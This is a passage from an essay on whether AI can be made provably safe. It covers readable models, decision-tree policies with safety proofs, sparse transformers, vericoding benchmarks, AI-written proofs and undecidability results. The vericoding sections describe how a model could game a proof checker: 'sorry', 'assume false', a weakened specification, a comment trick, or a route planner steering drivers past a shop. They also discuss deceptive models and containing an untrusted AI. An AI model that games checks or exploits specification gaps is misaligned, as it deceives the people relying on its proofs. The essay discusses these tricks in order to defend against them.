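Simple models do best on tables, such as a bank's records of past loans, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that for data like this the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. From records of defendants in Florida, a learning algorithm produced a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

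- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reported that they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which may draw on more than a hundred factors.

Rudin also gave a reason to expect such results. When outcomes are noisy, many different models do almost equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She acknowledged that finding it can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge.

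Later comparisons support Rudin in part. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that large collections of decision trees still beat neural networks on typical tables of around 10,000 rows. A year later Duncan McElfresh and colleagues found that the choice between the two made little difference on many of 176 datasets. But these collections add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, so nobody can read them the way one reads Rudin's rules. Networks have also improved. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned collections of trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) rates the performance of several readable models for tables as "moderate" compared with black boxes, though this is a summary judgement and not a measurement.

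So a readable model often loses little accuracy on tabular data, but one has to check this for each dataset. A proof cannot replace that check, because nobody can prove that a rule predicts future arrests. One can prove narrower claims about Rudin's rules, such as that an additional earlier offence never changes the prediction from "arrest" to "no arrest".

### Games, balancing and driving

In control tasks, researchers have extracted programs from networks and proved properties of those programs. The networks learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) converted such networks into decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a ball is to the left of some point. Each test and each action is a node.

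Their method, VIPER, lets the current tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation that comes up, and trains a new tree on those records. It gives each situation s the weight

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network would go on to earn from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it took action a first. When the ball in the video game Pong is far away, every move leads to much the same result and the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, one wrong move loses the point and the weight is large. Concentrating on such moments keeps the tree small. A tree with a perfect score at Pong needed 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with plain imitation.

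A newer method, SYMPOL, skips the network and trains the tree directly by trial and error. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compares SYMPOL's trees, which average about 50 nodes, with networks trained on the same tasks. Higher rewards are better in every row of this table.

| Method | Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
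|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| VIPER | Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| VIPER | Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| VIPER | Making a simulated robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| SYMPOL | Balancing a pole on a cart | about 50 | 500 | 500 |
| SYMPOL | Swinging up a pendulum | about 50 | −323 | −191 |
| SYMPOL | Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | about 50 | −57 | 241 |

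The trees match the networks on the easiest tasks, but on harder ones they need many more nodes or fall behind. LunarLander counts as solved at 200 points, so a score of −57 is a clear failure for small decision trees. Code in general can do better, since the LunarLander simulator comes with a short hand-written controller that can land the craft. That controller combines several measurements in one formula, which is awkward to reproduce in a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold.

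The Pong result is also limited because VIPER's tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, whereas the network worked from the image on the screen. A real car or robot has to turn its camera images into such numbers, usually with another network.

In a much larger comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distilled expert networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. These nearly always matched the experts on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. None reached the target score in Seaquest, a submarine game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe. The tiny networks failed there too, so this is better evidence about the limits of small policies than of code. A small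 tree best balanced reward and simplicity in Pong, and a small network did so in LunarLander.

The search for a program can also miss better programs. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. This matters less for verification than for human readers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through the deep trees VIPER produces, but a verifier can.

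### Good scores and safe behaviour

Some researchers have claimed that programs cope better than networks with unfamiliar situations, which would more than make up for a slightly lower score. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments behind this claim in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. In a car-racing simulator, an extracted program had managed new tracks on which the networks crashed, but it also drove more slowly. On one training track, it took 2 minutes 38 seconds a lap, compared with 1 minute 49 seconds for the networks.

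Rajabpour and colleagues retrained the networks with a reward that gave less incentive to drive fast. Of the networks that learned to complete their training track, 69% to 100% also completed each new track, and they were faster than the program on two of the four new tracks. The earlier comparison had not separated the benefit of using a program from the benefit of driving carefully. The researchers still think programs may generalise better on tasks that need structures that are hard for networks to learn, such as a stack (a list from which the newest item is always removed first).

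A program with a high score can still be unsafe. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER's 31-node decision tree played perfectly in 50 test games. An automated solver then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not lose in that situation, so the distillation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree and proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses.

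In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in trees that balance a pole on a cart. They calculated every state the cart and pole could reach, step by step, from all permitted starting positions. None of the trees with nearly perfect scores was provably safe for the full 200 steps, and one was provably safe only up to step 27. Some of these trees may still be safe, because the calculation errs on the side of caution. Further training on the situations that led to failure raised the average number of provably safe steps from about 64 to at least 93. On a second task, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the top within 200 steps.

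Sometimes developers want to verify a decision tree but keep using the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for groups of five to seven simulated drones. Their trees, with thousands of nodes each, chose the same action as the networks 78.2% of the time when given only the drones' raw observations, and 97.9% of the time when also given 50 features the researchers designed by hand. The trees satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including a collision probability below 1%, though the model used to verify them relied on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. Simulations of the original networks gave similar results, but these were sampled runs, which don't prove that the networks satisfy the properties.

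### Programs that AI discovers

AI can also search for code directly, with no trained network to imitate. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program and a separate evaluator scores each version. The model starts each new round from the best versions so far.

One of FunSearch's problems was to find as many points as possible, with no three on a line, in an eight-dimensional grid with three values in each direction (3⁸ = 6,561 points). The language model wrote a function that ranks the points, and the evaluator went down the ranking, adding every point that did not complete a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496. Two points determine the third point on their line, so anyone can check the answer by going through the set's 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set.

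AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, can rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google chose the formula over a neural network because it performed better and was easier to read, debug and predict. Later in 2025, Google researchers reported that a related system had written 14 forecasting programs that beat the official combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States.

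In these cases code beat earlier methods, and in the data centres a developer preferred code to a network. But the tasks suit this kind of search unusually well. A computer can run a candidate program and score it without human judgement, so the system can try a huge number of versions and keep small improvements. Many of the problems also have symmetries that a short program can exploit, for example to describe a set of 512 points much more briefly than a list can. A chatbot's work has neither advantage, because no formula scores an answer to a medical question or a letter of condolence, and nobody knows of a regularity that would let a short program produce all the good answers.

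A high score also doesn't prove that a program will work on new inputs. The solver's record for points on a grid is certain because the evaluator checks the finished set. The scheduling formula, however, has to work on jobs nobody has seen yet, and its reported gain was measured in use.

### Language models built to be readable

There is no complete program to compare with a general language model. The closest measurement comes from Hayes and colleagues, who replaced the attention patterns in a quarter of a model's heads with code and found that perplexity rose by at least 16% on average. In related work, researchers have measured how much capability a language model loses when its developers build it to be easier to understand.

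In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, down to about one non-zero weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons. For 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text.

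The circuits were clear enough for the researchers to find a weakness in the model. The model decides how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Better methods could reduce the gap, but the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they do not propose to build frontier models this way.

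Even with that trade-off, most of the model remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short Python function for each weight in a sample, describing when the weight has an effect but not what the effect is. For OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% for a small ordinary model.

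Limiting the number of active neurons seems to cost less than limiting the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories and found that the prediction error roughly follows

error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M measures how many neurons each layer has and K is how many of them may be active at once. Cutting K from 64 to 8 makes the error slightly worse, and about 2.3 times as many neurons make up for it. Their main model, with 8 active neurons out of 8,192 in each layer, has eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model with the same error. A language model that saw only a description of a neuron could tell which passages activated it 87% of the time, against 61% for the ordinary model. These models have five layers and a child's vocabulary, so the formula may not hold for larger ones.

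The approach with the least overhead so far leaves most of the network unchanged. Guide Labs's eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that this layer makes up 4% of the parameters and that its overhead does not grow with scale. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. One can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an output. But an ordinary transformer still computes which concepts apply, and part of the prediction goes through an unlabelled channel.

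None of these models is a program in Tegmark and Omohundro's sense, and nobody has proved a safety property of any of them. Extracted code could lose more or less accuracy than they do. They do show that the accuracy lost by making a model readable depends heavily on how much of it one wants to be able to read.

### Cheng's argument that no such program can exist

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that searching for a readable equivalent of a language model is hopeless. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

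1. Suppose that a language model can be fully explained.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes what it does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Expert systems were the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and wrote their knowledge down as if-then rules. The systems worked in some narrow fields but did not lead to general AI. Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

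The proof fails because it uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 the term means any set of readable rules. In step 4 it has to mean the systems people actually built, because only those have been tested. Their failure shows that specialists could not state enough of what they knew, not that no adequate rules exist. VIPER's tree for Pong has 769 nodes of if-then rules and scores as well as the network, although nobody could have dictated it in an interview.

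Defining "readable" more precisely does not fix the argument. A program that computes GPT-2's outputs by multiplying and adding its weights covers every input, and a person can read any line of it. If that program counts as a set of readable rules, step 4 is false, because the rules are exactly as capable as GPT-2. If it doesn't count, because nobody could take in the whole program, the argument applies only to programs small enough for a person to grasp. Provable-safety advocates need only a program with a machine-checkable proof, and that program can be too long for a person to grasp.

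Even if every step were right, it would follow only that the rules miss some of a model's abilities, not that they miss all the valuable ones. Language models can add, for example, and a few lines of code capture that useful ability completely.

Cheng's historical evidence still makes it less likely that a short set of rules for ordinary conversation exists, since capable people tried for decades to write such rules and failed. Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This is a serious obstacle to certifying the original network, but a less serious one to replacing it, because the replacement can differ wherever its answers are equally good. Tegmark is more hopeful than Cheng because he conjectures that models can put more of their knowledge into code as they become more intelligent.

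### What developers would accept

For simple control tasks, code is already competitive with the network. Small decision trees run quickly, match the network's score, and can be repaired. In simplified Pong, the repair added one question to the tree, and a new proof followed a few seconds later. For tabular data, readable models are often accurate enough, and Google chose code on its merits for scheduling in data centres.

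In other cases, specific kinds of program or readable model have done worse than ordinary networks. Trees of about 50 nodes cannot match a network at LunarLander, and weight-sparse transformers need far too much compute to replace ordinary ones. Each result rules out only one design. No verified code exists for general language models, so nobody has measured its accuracy, running cost or upkeep. Upkeep could be a large part of the total cost, since any change to a verified program may require a new proof.

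Tegmark and Omohundro do not really need verified code to perform as well as the network. Elsewhere in the paper they argue that provable safety would be worth "possibly large amounts of expense", and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. A company with unrestricted competitors could not reason that way. But under the hardware standard they propose, unproven networks could not run on powerful machines, so a verified program would only have to compete with other verified programs.

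## Can AI write verified code without anyone opening the network?

MIPS, VIPER and the methods for decompiling transformers all start with a trained network and work towards a program that behaves like it. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested having the model itself write out what it has learned as proof-carrying code, so that nobody has to study the network.

This route has since become the centre of Tegmark's proposal. In a short talk in November 2025, Tegmark urged AI developers not to deploy their most powerful future networks, but to have them write verified software instead. Tegmark did not mention interpretability. As an illustration, Tegmark imagined the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio working out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. Nobody would put Bengio on board to steer it. They would ask for the algorithm as code and verify it.

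Tegmark did not explain the change of emphasis, but language models had become much better programmers in the meantime. An early sign of this was that GPT-4 Turbo did almost as well as MIPS from examples alone.

### Does the share that models can write down grow?

The plan relies on Tegmark's conjecture that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. If the share shrinks instead, developers who insist on extracted code will give up more capability with each new generation of models and be more tempted to deploy the network itself.

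Tegmark's evidence is a single comparison between species, people and cats. Among people, those who know more may not be able to write down a larger share of what they know. A chess grandmaster knows far more than a beginner, but much of that knowledge is a feel for positions, so the grandmaster can probably write down a smaller share.

Programming scores measure how much a model can write, not what share of its knowledge it can express as programs, so better scores do not settle the question. Suppose one model can do 100 tasks and write good programs for 40 of them, while a stronger model can do 1,000 and write good programs for 300. The stronger model can write far more programs, but they cover 30% of the tasks it can do, compared with 40% for the weaker model.

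A direct test would compare each model with the programs it writes. Researchers would take several models of increasing ability and a broad sample of tasks that each can do. Each model would do every task itself, then write a program to do it. The researchers would then divide the program's score on new inputs by the model's score. If the conjecture is right, this ratio should be higher for stronger models.

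The ratio would depend heavily on the choice of tasks. It is already close to 1 for sorting a list and presumably close to 0 for judging whether a joke is funny. The researchers would also have to forbid programs that train or call another neural network, because that network would be no easier to verify than the original. Even then, a low ratio would be ambiguous, because a model might write worse programs than it is capable of writing. Tegmark offered no measurement of this kind.

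### The vericoding loop

Tegmark calls the practical side of the plan vericoding. A person writes a formal specification, and the AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a person describes a program in plain English and accepts whatever the AI writes. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested how well language models do at vericoding.

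One of their tasks is binary addition, the same task for which MIPS extracted a program. In Dafny, with simplified names, the specification looks roughly like this:

```
ghost predicate Bits(v: seq<int>)
{
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |v| ==> v[i] == 0 || v[i] == 1
}

ghost function Value(v: seq<int>): int
{
  if |v| == 0 then 0 else v[0] + 2 * Value(v[1..])
}

method Add(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (c: seq<int>)
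  requires Bits(a) && Bits(b)
  ensures Bits(c)
  ensures Value(c) == Value(a) + Value(b)
{
  // the AI writes this part
}
```

"Bits" means that a list contains only 0s and 1s. "Value" gives the number such a list represents, with the lowest bit first, so the list 0, 1, 1 has the value 6. The word "ghost" marks definitions that exist only for the proof and that the program cannot call. The last "ensures" line requires the value of the result to equal the sum of the two inputs' values, but does not define how to add them. The specification covers lists of any length, whereas the proof about MIPS's adder covered only ten bits.

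The process then runs as a loop:

1. A person supplies the specification, with gaps where the program and proof should go.
2. The AI fills the gaps. For the adder, it has to find a loop invariant, such as the equation that links the digits written so far to the carry.
3. A script searches the AI's text for known ways of cheating, and Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the completed file.
4. If both checks pass, the task is done. Otherwise, the AI receives the error messages and tries again. It may rewrite the program to make the proof easier.

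Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts per task, or ten for a hard set about arithmetic on long binary numbers. The models usually wrote a program easily but struggled with the proof.

The researchers have to search for cheating because proof languages let a programmer leave a step unproved while working on the rest. In Lean, the word "sorry" does this. In Dafny, "assume false" tells the verifier to accept a contradiction, from which anything follows. An AI could also replace the specification with one that is always true, so the researchers didn't let it edit that part. They also prepared for a trick that none of the models tried, which is to open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one so that the verifier ignores the specification in between.

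### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the researchers' quality checks. Language models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a system for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, so no single model did as well. Chiosa, Bursuc and colleagues (2026) published the journal version under the same title.

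*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 77 classical algorithms, with the same requirements in all three languages. The earlier benchmark had used somewhat different tasks for each language.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
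| Zhao and colleagues | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The last row used different tasks, so its lower scores do not show that models got worse. The languages rank in the same order in every row. Dafny hands most of the proof to an automated solver and lets programmers use whole numbers of any size. Verus programs have to account for the fixed-size numbers of a real machine, including overflow. In Lean, the AI has to construct much more of the proof itself. Zhao and colleagues also found that models differ in how well they use error messages. Repeated repair tripled Gemini 3's success rate in Dafny, but the open model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

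Progress on the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct was also somewhat slower than Tegmark's figure of 96% suggests. That figure again combines several models, and the best single model reached 89%. Longer solutions failed more often in all the benchmark's vericoding results, and most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. AI did worst in Lean on both benchmarks, yet Claude used Lean to write the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof took 11 days, runs to 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. This was mathematics, not software, and the statement to prove was only a line long, but the result removes most of the doubt about whether AI can write long formal proofs.

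### What people still have to trust

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The model can even be trying to deceive people, provided the rest of the process is sound.

The specification also has to be checked. Bursuc and colleagues examined a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Even when a specification is correct, an untrusted author can exploit the freedom it leaves. For example, if a route planner only has to return a route at most 10% longer than the shortest, its author can steer drivers past a particular shop and the proof will still be valid.

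People lose some of this protection if they let the AI write the specification too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had Claude describe an existing piece of software in formal languages, mainly Lean, and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it does not prove the software correct. The proofs are about the AI's own description of the software, which somebody has to check.

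How much trust the checker requires depends on the language. Metamath's checker is 300 lines long, but Dafny and Verus rely on a large automated solver, and a bug in the solver could make them accept a false claim. So the language with the highest scores doesn't have the smallest checker. Lean has a small core, called the kernel, that checks every step. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are verified. An AI that found a bug in one checker would then also need to get a false proof past the others.

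A checker can also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. It also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Verified code can also fail because of the software that compiles and runs it. The compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, and the runtime, supporting code that manages things such as memory, can both contain errors. One programmer tested a verified version of the compression library zlib on many unusual inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

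Engineers can remove the compiler from this list by proving properties of the machine instructions directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two companies believe is the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. The method works for any programming language, because all programs end up as machine instructions. It still needs accurate mathematical descriptions of the processor and Linux, and it cannot rule out physical faults such as the bit flips in a Rowhammer attack.

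### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest demonstration so far began with existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which continually feeds random inputs to open-source software and records crashes, a practice called fuzzing. For each part of a library, someone has written an entry point, a short piece of code that passes any string of bytes to that part. Each entry point therefore suggests a simple specification, that the program must not crash on any input.

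Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

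The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 per entry point. People spent about 20 person-years on the original proof of seL4, which took about 200,000 lines to cover roughly 8,700 lines of C code. But the seL4 proof established that the code does what its specification requires, a much stronger result than the no-crash property, which a compression library would satisfy even if it replaced every file with an empty one.

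Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This is good evidence that the proofs were not empty, because a trivially true property would not have exposed any bugs. Claude could prove some entry points safe only after patching them, and could not prove others safe at all. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved entry points and the proofs for code that needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

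The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs do not directly cover the copies of these libraries that most people run. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the entry points reach.

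Alperen Keles, a researcher who is optimistic about formal verification, objects to how people describe such results. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state which properties of which program they have proved. When verification took years, other experts examined a project's specification closely, and a researcher's reputation suffered if the specification was trivial. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software by perhaps a thousand, far more than those experts can review. Keles notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did both state the limits of their recent proofs.

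### Signal

In the November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that the team was verifying Signal, a widely used app for encrypted messages, and that it would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cites this effort, called Signal Shot, as an example of attempts to verify major applications end to end.

Google DeepMind published the most substantial result on Signal in November 2026. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that a team of AI agents, AlphaProof Code, verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. Verification at that level is valuable because a programming error can make a messaging protocol insecure even when its design is sound. The agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean, though EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind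 Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million.

The proof covered a small test program, not the app people have on their phones. The program sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages using part of libsignal, the library the app relies on. The proof did not cover the rest of libsignal or the app's interface, where a mistake could show a message to the wrong person without breaking any cryptography. Proofs of cryptographic security also generally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, which nobody has proved.

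Even so, AI has progressed well beyond verified functions of under 100 lines in about a year. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating systems are the parts of a computer where verification is most useful and people can say most precisely what they want.

### Software that AI writes, and software it runs on

These proofs cover the code a model writes, not the neural network that writes it. Suppose a model writes a program that controls an insulin pump, with a proof that no dose exceeds a limit set by doctors. The proof holds even if the model is unreliable in every other respect. But if a patient asks the same model whether to stop taking insulin, the proof gives no reason to trust the answer.

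Verified code could also protect the computers on which AI runs. A RAND study from June 2026 examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure, according to a one-sentence summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The infrastructure depends on the kind of libraries and machine code that Claude and AlphaProof Code verified. A verified system could stop unauthorised programs from reading a model's weights. It could also provide the sealed container in which Dalrymple would keep an untrusted AI while it writes software, which would limit what the AI can reach but would not ensure that its advice is good.

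Vericoding can therefore replace general models only to the extent that people can turn the models' work into finished software. Usage data give only a rough idea of how much of the work that is. A 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, conducted with OpenAI, found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing, while only about 4% concerned programming. The study covered consumer accounts, so it left out much of the professional use of AI for coding. It also counted messages, and one program can replace thousands of them.

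Some of these requests could go to ordinary software. If a million people ask how much tax they owe, a single verified calculator could answer them all faster and more reliably than a chatbot. The same is true of converting units, checking a timetable or planning a delivery route. For each task, a model might be needed only once, to write the program.

Verified code could only partly replace a network that answers factual questions. A proof can guarantee that a database returns exactly what someone stored in it, but not that the stored facts are true. People also ask questions in their own words, and a program that could interpret any question on any subject would be something like a language model. A small network could translate the question into a database query, and verified code could do the rest. A mistranslated question would still get the wrong answer, although the user could read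 the query and correct it.

Writing and advice are much harder to hand over to verified code. Someone who wants help with a letter to a grieving friend needs only one good letter, and a program that could write good letters for everybody would need most of what the model knows about people. A proof would also need a formal definition of a good letter, and there isn't one. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to its seat, where much depends on taste. Keles thinks one can verify particular properties of software like user interfaces, but that no single notion of correctness applies to it.

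In Tegmark's rocket example, the only task is steering, which a computer repeats many times a second, and physics determines whether the rocket arrives. Bengio also supervises students and judges research proposals, and nobody would expect a program to do either.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, do some work that verified code can handle and some that requires judgement. An agent that runs a small company's accounts could write verified code for the payroll, but it would also have to notice a suspicious invoice and decide whether to call the supplier. Verified software could restrict the agent, for example by blocking any payment above a fixed sum. But an uncertified network would still judge the invoice, unless the company gives that job back to a person.

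## Do undecidability theorems rule out certifying general AI?

Several papers from 2026 argue that general AI will remain impossible to certify, however good proof tools become. They build on long-accepted results in computer science, above all Rice's theorem, published in 1953. Those results are correct, but each new paper adds an assumption, and its conclusion about AI depends on that assumption.

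### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never deletes a file" is one example. The theorem does not apply to "contains the word 'delete'", because that is a property of the program's text and a simple search can check it.

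The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure always gets this right. Suppose a procedure H did. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When G receives its own code, H's prediction about G is wrong either way.

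Now suppose someone had a procedure to determine whether a program ever opens a certain safe. For any program P, they could write this one:

```
simulate P
open_safe()
```

The simulation keeps P from touching the real safe, so the new program opens the safe if and only if P stops. A procedure that could always determine whether a program will open the safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other behaviours, as long as the second line is a program that differs in that behaviour from one that runs forever without doing anything.

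### Certifying behaviour on every input

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, gives every AI system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and counts it as aligned if the score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. A verifier examines a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all of these properties:

- soundness: it never approves a misaligned system;
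- completeness: it never rejects an aligned one;
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

Part of the case rests on known results. If the systems can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete, even a slow one. The theorem does not apply to ordinary feedforward networks, because they always finish, but Katz and colleagues' result about ReLU networks makes a fast, sound and complete verifier for them very unlikely. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models have limited context and finite precision, so the result about speed applies to them but undecidability does not.

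The rest of the case concerns testing, which Agarwal illustrates with a model that has a single weight θ and outputs 1 if its input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. Inputs run from 0 to 1, and the model counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of them, so θ must be at most 0.05. A model with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give the same answers at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. A verifier that runs only those nine tests must treat both models alike, so it either approves the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one. Adding more tests doesn't solve this, because any finite number of tests leaves gaps between the inputs tested.

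The argument relies on the assumption that the alignment score depends on every possible input while the verifier learns about the model only by running it. But θ is the model's only weight, and anyone who reads it knows whether the model is aligned. The argument holds for testing but doesn't apply to methods that read the weights, as both interpretability and formal verification do. For instance, the proof that a clamp never exceeds 1 covers infinitely many inputs without trying any of them.

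Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds certified at most 49% of the square. This low coverage reflects a weakness of interval bounds, the crudest method available. The network has two inputs, so its 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so an exact verifier could quickly prove the property for the whole square or find a counterexample.

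Agarwal advises anyone who publishes a safety claim to state which of the three properties they gave up and which inputs the claim covers. This advice does not depend on the disputed step.

### Certifying a system that keeps changing

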